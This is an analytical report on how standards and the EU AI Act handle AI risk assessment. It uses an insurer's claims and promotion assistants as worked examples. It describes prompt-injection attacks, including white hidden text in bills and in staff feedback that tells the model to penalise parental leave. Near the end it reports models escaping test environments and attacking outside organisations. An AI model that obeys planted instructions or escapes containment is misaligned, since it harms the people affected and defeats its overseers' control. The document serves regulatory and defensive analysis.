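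Zhou recommends keeping successful attacks as regression tests, which a company repeats after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. The insurer could run its 20 successful bills through the system each time the supplier updates the model, but it would also need some new attacks. Competition organisers need new attacks too, and Dziemian and colleagues planned to hold their competition regularly with new scenarios. The competition had run several more times by August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

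### What monitoring adds after release

Monitoring can give the insurer some evidence on the number of attacks, which its test could not measure. AESIA's separate guide to monitoring describes collecting data from a system and turning them into indicators, according to Mondaq's summary. The insurer could count bills containing text invisible to a human reader, wrong payments found in the weekly checks, and refusals that reviewers overturn. It should record what the assistant does as well as the reasons it gives, because a successful attack can include an innocent-looking explanation.

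The monitoring itself needs testing. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes testing for every trigger an attacker might have hidden in a model as impossible. It recommends monitors that detect drops in performance during use, and simulated attacks to check that the monitors work. The insurer could put a doctored bill among the 100 paid claims that an employee checks each week. If the employee misses it, the estimate of 49 payments after a successful attack is too low.

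Suppose the insurer detects six campaigns in the first six months instead of the expected two, and as far as it knows, none succeeds. That pace would mean 12 a year. Even if the team counts the six failures as further clean tests, giving it 26 in total, the chance of at least one success per year could be as high as 75%. The probability score rises to 3 and the risk score to 6, which is above the limit, although the assistant is no easier to fool than before. The team would need another 26 clean campaigns to bring the risk score back down to 4.

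## What do international, American and British standards ask for?

The insurer found its two new risks because its team chose to look for them. A standard could have required the team to look, but how much it would have helped depends on the kind of requirement. A process requirement might be to identify threats to the assistant every year and record them. A test requirement would be to attack the assistant with hidden instructions before release. A result requirement would be to keep successful attacks within a set limit, such as no more than one in 1,000 attempts.

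A team can meet the process requirement without thinking of hidden instructions. It can meet the test requirement just by running the test, even if half the attacks succeed. Only the result requirement depends on how the assistant behaves.

None of the documents discussed here is a law, so an organisation follows them by choice or because a customer or regulator insists. European committees are also drafting prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity to support the EU's AI Act.

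### General risk management

ISO 31000 recommends ways to manage any kind of risk in any organisation. Auditors don't certify organisations against it because it contains only recommendations. Under the 2018 edition, an organisation should look for risks whether or not it controls their sources. It should also consider threats and weaknesses, the limits of its knowledge, and the assumptions of the people assessing the risks. That last point could have helped the insurer's team, which assumed without noticing that every bill would be in euros. The guidelines are too general to mention manipulated inputs or attacks on AI.

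ISO is preparing a third edition. Its *Risk management* lists a committee draft that will replace the 2018 text, and comments on the draft closed on 1 March 2026.

IEC 31010, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a catalogue of techniques to use with ISO 31000. It covers scenario analysis, HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees, but not red teaming. Each organisation chooses the techniques that suit it. The catalogue also includes brainstorming and risk registers, so a team that brainstorms about typical claims and writes down three risks has used two recognised techniques. The current edition dates from 2019, and the Japanese Standards Association (2025) listed no revision of it in December 2025.

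### The ISO standards for AI

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the guidelines of ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It is the only one of these standards that auditors can certify an organisation against. Both AI standards list risk sources or measures against them, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024).

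An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification must have a procedure for identifying and evaluating risks to its AI objectives, and the procedure must give consistent results when repeated. The organisation must also assess how its systems could affect people and society, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that is predictable from how people behave, such as a claims handler sending injury claims to an assistant built for property damage. The organisation decides how to test its systems and what counts as passing.

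ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessments. It covers unintended uses, foreseeable misuse and system failures, so a team that follows it has to think beyond typical claims. It doesn't set a test that the system must pass.

### The American framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST divides the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into numbered subcategories. The wording of several subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) comes close to requiring a search for unusual failures.

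Under MAP 1.1, the organisation documents the system's intended purposes, the types of users, the settings in which people will use it, and the organisation's own assumptions about all of these. Under MAP 2.2, it also documents the limits of the system's knowledge. An insurer following both might have recorded that it had tested its system only on bills in euros, and a reader with a holiday home in Denmark might have objected that bills there are in kroner.

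Under MAP 5.1, the organisation estimates likelihood and severity "based on expected use", past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders "or other data". Because of the "or", a team could rely on expected use alone.

Under MEASURE 2.3, the organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. A sample of last year's claims would be enough. Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development, but it doesn't have to remove the limitations it finds.

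MEASURE 2.6, on safety, comes closest to requiring a particular result. It calls for the organisation to show that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". For the insurer, checking that the assistant fails safely would mean sending it kroner bills and medical reports and confirming that it passes them to a person. MEASURE 2.7 calls for the organisation to evaluate and document security and resilience but sets no level for either.

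NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says the framework is being revised and that NIST proposed a version for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, in April 2026. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). None of those deletions concerns attacks or unusual conditions, but other changes in the revision could. NIST has not yet published the new text.

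### More specific American guidance

The Generative AI Profile (NIST, 2024), published in July 2024, suggests optional actions for the framework's subcategories. Under MAP 5.1, the subcategory about expected use, it suggests adversarial role-play, red teaming or chaos testing (deliberately disrupting a system to see how it copes) to find unforeseen failures. Under MEASURE 2.7, it suggests red teaming against prompt injection and other attacks. An organisation that followed these suggestions would probably have found the white text on the repair bill.

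NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Each type of attack has an identifier. The insurer could put the identifier for indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, in its register so that the supplier of its model knows exactly which attack the row refers to.

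The taxonomy doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because Vassilev and colleagues consider that too dependent on context. They also chose not to cover how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given what is known about attacks and defences. The taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker, so a team working only from it would miss the honest customer's kroner bill.

Vassilev and colleagues explain why a test can't settle the matter. They cite a finding that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Testing can still close off many attacks and make the remaining ones too much trouble for most attackers. But an organisation that trusts a model with important decisions may also need other measures, such as the insurer's separate program for approving payments. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof,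 built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

On 9 November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy, with comments due by 18 December. The draft calls AI systems "SI systems", short for super intelligence, the heading under which NIST now lists its AI work. According to NIST's announcement, the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and has a new index of them. That makes it more relevant than the existing taxonomy to the claims assistant, which can pay money as well as produce text.

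NIST's general guidance on registers, such as Quinn and colleagues' guide, also emphasises scenarios. A draft described in NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) encourages organisations to describe technology risks, including those from AI, as scenarios with financial and other consequences, so that executives can compare them with ordinary business risks.

### A European security standard and a British toolkit

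ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from design to the end of a system's life, and it treats data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks specific to AI, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The principles include evaluating threats and testing the system. Suppliers, integrators and operators can all use the standard, so the insurer and its model supplier could both work from it.

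The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) on 8 September for public bodies that build, buy or run AI systems. It is guidance and a starting point rather than a complete method. Teams should identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem". Its long list of questions includes how the system performs in unexpected situations, who the new attackers might be, whether developers trained the model under adversarial conditions, and whether anyone has tested it for vulnerabilities before release.

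This is the clearest instruction in any of these documents to look beyond expected behaviour. But the toolkit's scoring method obscures differences between the unlikely events a team finds. Likelihood is scored from 1 to 5, and everything below 5% scores 1, whereas the national risk register divides the same range into three bands. A loss of more than £1 million gets the highest impact score of 5. If a new control reduced the chance of a £5 million loss from 4% to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall from £200,000 to £5,000, but the risk score would stay at 1 × 5 = 5. The likelihood scale also has no time period, so a team could again rate the refused plumber's bill per claim instead of per year.

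The toolkit mentions red teaming only as a possible response to one risk, poor accuracy or performance. Its security entry suggests defences such as authentication and limits on the number of requests. A team that reads the toolkit in order may therefore consider red teaming only after it has finished listing risks, although red teaming is one of the better ways to find them.

### Process, test or result

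The table compares the ten documents.

| Document | Status | Manipulated inputs and unusual conditions | Scenario analysis or adversarial testing | Process, test or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Guidelines; new edition in draft | Threats, weaknesses and assumptions in general | Scenarios in general terms | Process |
| IEC 31010 (2019) | Guidance | Depends on the technique chosen | Scenario analysis | Process |
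| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance | AI risk sources | Neither required | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements; auditors can certify | Foreseeable misuse; AI risk sources | Neither required | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance | Unintended use, foreseeable misuse, failures | Neither required | Process |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary; under revision | Security; use beyond the system's knowledge limits | Neither named in the subcategories | Process and tests; a result relative to the organisation's own tolerance |
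| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Voluntary | Prompt injection; unforeseen failures | Adversarial testing | Suggested tests |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Voluntary; successor in draft | Attacks only | Discusses adversarial testing | None; a shared vocabulary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection | Threat evaluation and security testing | Process and tests |
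| UK AI Risk Management Toolkit (2026) | Guidance for public bodies | Questions about unexpected situations and attackers | Scenarios; adversarial testing as an optional response | Process |

The documents that apply to every organisation mostly describe a process. Tests for particular attacks appear in documents on narrower subjects, such as generative AI or security. None of the ten sets a fixed maximum success rate for attacks.

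There is good reason not to set a single limit in ISO/IEC 42001, which can cover both a film recommender and an insulin pump. Even for one type of system, a limit is hard to write. The standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and how success is judged, since all of these affect the measured rate, and these specifications would need updating as attacks improved.

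The car industry's ISO 21448 goes further by having developers estimate the risk from scenarios they haven't found, though it sets no universal limit. But a driving function has a narrower task than a general-purpose model, and its developers can at least agree on what counts as a collision.

### Could a register of expected behaviour conform?

If the insurer had applied for ISO/IEC 42001 certification with its first register, it would have met the requirements for risk assessment on a narrow reading. The team scored every risk by a repeatable method, chose responses and named owners, and the requirements don't specify which kinds of input a team has to consider.

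The impact assessment is more of an obstacle because it has to cover foreseeable misuse, so a register that lists only expected behaviour probably doesn't conform. But the insurer could fix this by adding one row for claims handlers who forward injury claims. The register would still have no row for hidden instructions, bills in kroner or refusals based on invented exclusions.

An auditor can reasonably demand that the insurer search soundly for risks, but not that it list every one. One could object that the insurer must identify whatever threatens its objectives, as paying for excluded repairs plainly does, but this reading would make every overlooked risk a breach, including those nobody could have thought of.

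NIST's framework gives organisations even more discretion. MEASURE 2.6 and MEASURE 2.7 both refer to risks or qualities "as identified in the map function", so a team that leaves attackers out when it maps the risks has nothing about them to measure later. The insurer could also have shown that its remaining risk was within its tolerance, because every row of the first register was within the limit and the hidden instruction wasn't on the list. The team would still have had to show that the assistant fails safely beyond its knowledge limits, which an assessment of typical claims can't do. However, NIST lets organisations choose which subcategories to use and says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", so an organisation can't really fail to conform.

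Defenders of process standards can reply that nobody applies them by wording alone. An experienced auditor would ask how the insurer identified its risks, and would find it odd that a company that deals with fraud every day had listed no fraudsters. The auditor can also compare the register with the lists of risk sources in ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that using such a list makes a team much less likely to overlook a risk, although they warn that their own catalogue is not exhaustive. The Generative AI Profile specifies much of what MAP 5.1 leaves open.

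The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has issued a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. One section covers testing and another covers internal audit and independent challenge, so a bank should expect questions about both.

This reply is fairly convincing for well-known attacks. Indirect prompt injection has a NIST identifier and a place in a European standard, and an auditor in 2026 who didn't ask about it would be doing a poor job. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not the assistant. The auditor reads records and interviews staff, but doesn't normally test the assistant with doctored bills. If the register entry reads "prompt injection: tested, low", the auditor may not find out that the test consisted of three attempts.

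The reply is weaker for edge cases, because no general list of AI risks includes cases such as an optician's bill in kroner or a door broken by firefighters. An auditor can ask whether the team used HAZOP or a similar method, but usually knows less about unusual claims than the insurer's staff do.

The documents help least with rare failures. Under MEASURE 2.3, the insurer could report no wrongful refusals in a test of 1,000 typical claims or in a test of 150,000. Both would be demonstrations in realistic conditions. The larger test is far stronger evidence that wrongful refusals are rare, but NIST's wording lets the insurer choose the sample size.

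## What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, unlike NIST's voluntary suggestions. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks.

The claims assistant isn't high-risk, so the detailed requirements don't apply to it. But suppose the insurer builds a second assistant on the same model for its personnel department. It reads managers' reviews and colleagues' feedback and recommends whom to promote, which is a high-risk use. The insurer is this system's provider, the party with most of the duties under the Act, because it developed the assistant and puts it into service under its own name.

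A test on typical reviews would miss two possible problems. One is a manipulated input. An employee competing for a job could write feedback on a rival and add, in white letters, an instruction to mark down anyone who has taken parental leave. The other is an edge case. The insurer's German office rates its staff from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), while the head office uses 5 for the best, so an excellent employee who moves from Germany looks like one of the worst.

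### What Article 9 asks a provider to look for

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system exists. The table summarises the four steps listed in the article's second paragraph (European Commission, *Article 9*).

| Step | What the provider does | Which risks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Those that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose |
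| (b) | Estimates and evaluates risks | Those that may emerge under the intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| (c) | Evaluates other risks | Those that data from the system's use after release bring to light |
| (d) | Adopts measures | Those identified under (a) |

Taken literally, these steps leave a gap. The article never mentions attacks, and step (a) mentions only the intended purpose. Misuse first appears in step (b), which covers estimating risks, and step (d) requires measures only against the risks from step (a). A provider could argue that it must estimate a risk that arises only from misuse but doesn't have to address it. The sixth paragraph seems to support this, since it requires tests to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

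Other parts of Article 9 make this argument hard to defend. A provider can't estimate a risk without first identifying it, so step (b) must involve some identification. The fifth paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" as far as technically feasible, including the risks from misuse in step (b). The sixth paragraph also requires tests to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 15, which does mention attacks.

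The Act's introduction supports the same conclusion. Its numbered recitals explain what the legislators wanted. Courts use them to interpret unclear provisions, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, the provider should identify and mitigate risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, including risks from the system's interaction with its environment. aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, reads Article 9 broadly, as requiring an assessment of use outside the intended purpose, for example by a malicious actor.

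Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. Nobody can yet eliminate prompt injection, but the insurer can mitigate it, for instance by having the model fill in a form and an ordinary program calculate the recommendation. This limit therefore doesn't justify leaving the white text off the register.

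The risk must also be known or reasonably foreseeable. Hidden instructions easily meet this test in 2026. The reversed scale is less certain to meet it, because everyone in the German office knows about the scale but the project team at head office may not. A regulator could reasonably say that the team should have asked.

### A threshold can hide an edge case

Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing the system against them. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, but they must suit the system's intended purpose.

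Suppose the insurer decides that the promotion assistant may misjudge at most 1% of employees. It tests 300 randomly chosen personnel files and finds no errors, which is just enough by the rule of three. If two employees in 1,000 have moved from Germany, the test has about a 55% chance of including none of them:

(1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Misjudging every one of these employees would add only 0.2 percentage points to the assistant's overall error rate, so it could meet the threshold while failing everyone who transferred from Germany. A separate threshold for transferred employees would prevent this, but the insurer has to think of that group first.

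The provider must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A limit on each row of the register, such as AESIA's limit of 4, isn't enough to judge the whole system, because many risks that are each within the limit can add up to an unacceptable total.

### What Article 15 adds

Article 15 deals with robustness and cybersecurity, so it covers both of the promotion assistant's problems more directly. The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Two offices with opposite rating scales are an example of an inconsistency. The paragraph suggests backup or fail-safe plans. For example, the insurer could send a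 file to a person whenever its reviews come from more than one office.

The fifth paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That phrase describes manipulated inputs in general, including those that look nothing like a normal document.

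A provider of a high-risk system therefore can't rely on an assessment of expected behaviour alone. If the insurer's team has never considered doctored feedback, it can't justify saying that the promotion assistant can resist such feedback.

Article 15 requires a result, as the strictest kind of standard does, but it doesn't specify how good the result must be. The fourth paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible, while the fifth, which covers attacks, requires them to be resilient. Taken literally, the fifth is stricter, and no system built on a language model could meet it. But it also requires the technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The insurer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a 2% attack success rate per doctored document is appropriate for decisions about people's careers.

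*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. One difficulty is that the law and machine learning research use different terms. Article 15 leaves others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods, with encouragement from the Commission. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which the provider has tested the system.

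### Is planting an instruction a form of misuse?

Under the Act, foreseeable misuse has to be a use of the system. It isn't obvious that the employee who hides an instruction in a rival's feedback is "using" the assistant.

On one reading, only the personnel department is using the assistant, as the insurer intended, and the employee has only written a document. The doctored feedback is then a risk that arises under the intended purpose, so it belongs in step (a), and step (d) requires measures against it. This is probably the best reading for indirect prompt injection, because the assistant's purpose is to read what other people have written. It also removes the gap in Article 9 for this kind of attack.

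On another reading, the employee is using the assistant when they make it do something. The definition of misuse doesn't require the person to be an authorised user or to mean well. Recital 65 refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", and it is quite predictable that somebody will cheat to get a promotion.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, somewhat supports this second reading. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can apply even to a provider that never intended such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that providers should take foreseeable misuse into account, including foreseeable attempts to get around the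 safeguards without significant technical changes. So the legislators counted deliberate trickery as misuse, at least for this ban. The analogy is imperfect, because someone who tricks an image generator is plainly its user.

Recital 37 of the amendment makes it hard to argue that attacks by third parties belong only under Article 15 and that a provider's Article 9 register can ignore them. The recital lists vulnerability to such attacks among the AI-specific risks that the high-risk requirements address. It also cites a paragraph of Article 9 as one of the provisions that let a company include its assessment of AI-specific risks in an existing risk management system. That would make little sense if risk management didn't have to cover attacks.

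The word "unauthorised" in Article 15 could also be read in two ways. The insurer authorised the employee to submit a document when it asked for feedback, but nobody authorised the employee to change the assistant's recommendation. If permission to submit a document counted as authorisation, Article 15 would not cover attacks by customers, employees and suppliers, who write most of the documents such systems read.

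A provider that treats hidden instructions purely as misuse, rather than as an attack, could more easily justify not training its system to resist them. Under Recital 65, dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require the provider to give the system specific additional training, although the recital encourages such training where necessary and appropriate. Article 15 contains no similar exception for attacks.

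Article 9 covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An instruction that penalises parental leave could lead to discrimination, so it qualifies. If an employee hides an instruction that only secures a larger bonus at the insurer's expense, Article 9 may not apply, but Article 15 still requires the system to resist the attempt.

The table shows where four possible failures of the promotion assistant would fall.

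| Failure | Article 9 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback contains a hidden instruction | Intended purpose or foreseeable misuse, depending on the reading | Resilience to attacks |
| The assistant misreads the German scale | Intended purpose, if the risk is reasonably foreseeable | Resilience to errors and inconsistencies |
| The assistant misjudges one ordinary file in 50,000 | Intended purpose, but probably within the provider's threshold | An appropriate level of accuracy |
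| A manager uses the recommendations to decide whom to dismiss | Foreseeable misuse | No specific rule |

The four steps in Article 9 don't explicitly cover attacks, but the rest of the Act fills most of that gap. No court has tested this reading, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The Act covers edge cases and rare failures less clearly, because it gives no examples of them comparable to its list of attacks. How much a provider must do about edge cases and rare failures depends on what a regulator considers foreseeable and on thresholds that the provider sets itself.

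### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific tasks. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, issued drafts on risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282) in May 2026. Both drafts can still change. Only samples are public, and they contain the introductions, many of the definitions and the tables of contents. The clause titles show which subjects the drafts cover, but not what a provider has to do.

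The risk management draft, available from iTeh Standards, repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds two notes. One says that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", so a provider following the draft couldn't consider only honest mistakes, such as a manager misunderstanding what the promotion assistant is for. The other says that foreseeable behaviour includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users, but it is unclear whether an outsider who only writes a document counts as a user.

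The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't set acceptable levels, so the insurer would still choose its own limit.

The table of contents is more promising for scenario analysis. Under "Risk identification", one clause covers foreseeable misuse, and another is titled "Identification of hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations". An annex gives examples of hazards with their scenarios and harms. If the second clause matches its title, a provider will have to describe how a hazard leads to harm instead of just listing "bias" or "cyberattack". The title doesn't show how many scenarios a provider must write, or whether any of them must involve an attacker.

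CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5). It defines indirect prompt injection as an attack and names documents as one possible source of the embedded instructions. The doctored feedback fits this definition, so it no longer matters whether the employee is a user.

The draft defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input changed slightly from a typical or expected one. Gilmer and colleagues had already objected in 2018 to this focus on small changes. The separate definitions of prompt injection cover some of the inputs this leaves out, but a photograph of somebody else's broken glasses would be neither an adversarial example nor a prompt injection. It might still fall under the draft's broader term "model evasion", which covers attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

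The clause titles describe a fairly complete testing programme. "Adversarial testing" has subsections on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and "Attacker knowledge assumptions". Other titles cover threats to generative AI, red-team testing, events that trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. A provider would probably have to write down what it assumes attackers know, as in a threat model. That would make it harder to report a low attack success rate without mentioning that the testers knew nothing about the system.

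It isn't clear whether the acceptance criteria include a maximum success rate for attacks. The draft's introduction says that AI-specific cybersecurity risks "cannot be fully eliminated" and that the draft doesn't guarantee protection against every possible attack. If a technique isn't reasonably available, the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense while defences are changing quickly, but it could also let a provider use a weak defence if the justification is well written.

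The two drafts are meant to work together. The cybersecurity draft offers methods for finding threats and vulnerabilities that the provider can then consider in its main risk management system, without creating a second one. However, the drafts define risk differently. A note in the cybersecurity draft describes how attacks can harm an organisation, while the risk management draft leaves such risks out. An attack that costs only the insurer money could therefore appear in its cybersecurity analysis but not in its main risk assessment.

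Neither draft's public text deals directly with cases like the German rating scale. The cybersecurity draft excludes them because no attacker is involved. The risk management draft could cover them under hazards and scenarios, but only if someone thought to include them.

### When the high-risk rules start to apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists directly, including promotion decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

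The Act applies to a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the insurer puts the promotion assistant into service in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it may never have to comply with Articles 9 and 15 for that system. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

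This exception suits ordinary products better than systems that face attackers. A well-maintained lift that was safe in 2027 will probably still be safe in 2029, but a promotion assistant can become much easier to fool over the same period, even if its design stays the same, because employees can learn new attacks. It is also unclear whether an update to the underlying model would count as a significant change.

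A company that wants to prepare early has few official standards to follow. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026, the Commission had published a reference to one standard under the Act, EN 18286, which took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

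EN 18286 covers the policies and procedures that Article 17 requires a provider to have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set of standards that will include risk management and cybersecurity. Following EN 18286 therefore gives the insurer no presumption that it has identified the right risks or that its system resists attacks.

Under the amendment, a high-risk system can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, if that law applies to it. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Recital 19 limits this option to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. Encrypted connections and good passwords would do little against an instruction hidden in white text, so a regulator should check whether the declaration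 covers manipulated inputs.

### Models without an intended purpose

Almost every step in Article 9 depends on the system's intended purpose. That approach works for the promotion assistant but not for the general-purpose model inside it, which can also write software, translate poems and plan holidays. Limiting the model's assessment to its intended purpose would set no clear boundary, so the Act handles such models differently.

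The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning the risk that the most capable models will cause widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also assess the sources of those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

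Article 55 is therefore more explicit than Article 9, which requires testing but doesn't state that anyone has to act as an attacker. However, Article 55 is narrower in one respect, because the developer has to look only for systemic risks. A prompt injection that helps someone shut down power stations would qualify, but the insurer can't assume that its supplier has tested for one that denies a single employee a promotion, because that wouldn't be a systemic risk.

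The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A stricter rule applies when a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

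That second duty does not apply if the original provider clearly states that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will have an incentive to say this in their terms. The insurer should read those terms before it adapts a ready-made system, because it might otherwise take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the supplier's list of known failures.

### Scenarios in the Code of Practice

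The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet Article 55. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others.

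This is closer to full scenario analysis than anything in Article 9. A developer has to describe how its model could contribute to a harm such as cyberattacks, not just list the harm in its register with a benchmark score. The description also helps it decide what to test. But the Code leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail largely to the developer.

The Code also covers the "owner" column of the register. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and checking independently that the arrangements work. The last, called risk assurance, is easy to neglect. In the insurer's case, the head of claims owns the risk of hidden instructions, but somebody else should check that the weekly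 review of paid claims happens.

The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to Recital 41 of the amendment, following a code of practice doesn't give a developer a presumption of conformity, although developers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Commission can still ask whether a developer's scenarios were good enough.

### How well do developers look for unknown risks?

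Many developers describe how they manage the most serious risks in a public safety framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 evaluation that criticised Nvidia's use of red-team findings, compared twelve of these frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 criteria covered four areas, including risk identification.

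Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. One of the most common weaknesses was that companies didn't search systematically for unknown risks. Their frameworks generally started with a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set out what the company would do if a model became capable of causing them.

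This resembles the insurer's first register, although the risks are much larger. The Code's requirement to look for other systemic risks addresses this weakness if the Commission enforces it.

The evaluation scored what companies had published, and a company may do more or less than its framework describes. The percentages also depend on how the evaluators weighted their criteria, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company finds 35% of its risks. Still, a regulator or customer can't give a company much credit for a risk search that nobody has described.

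### The Commission's first inquiries

The first test of these rules involves failures that happened while developers were testing their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. AISI later compared its own incidents with these.

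The Commission was discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models the next day. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

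On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. They could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. So far, the Commission has only requested information and has not found that either company broke the law.

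The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers these tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

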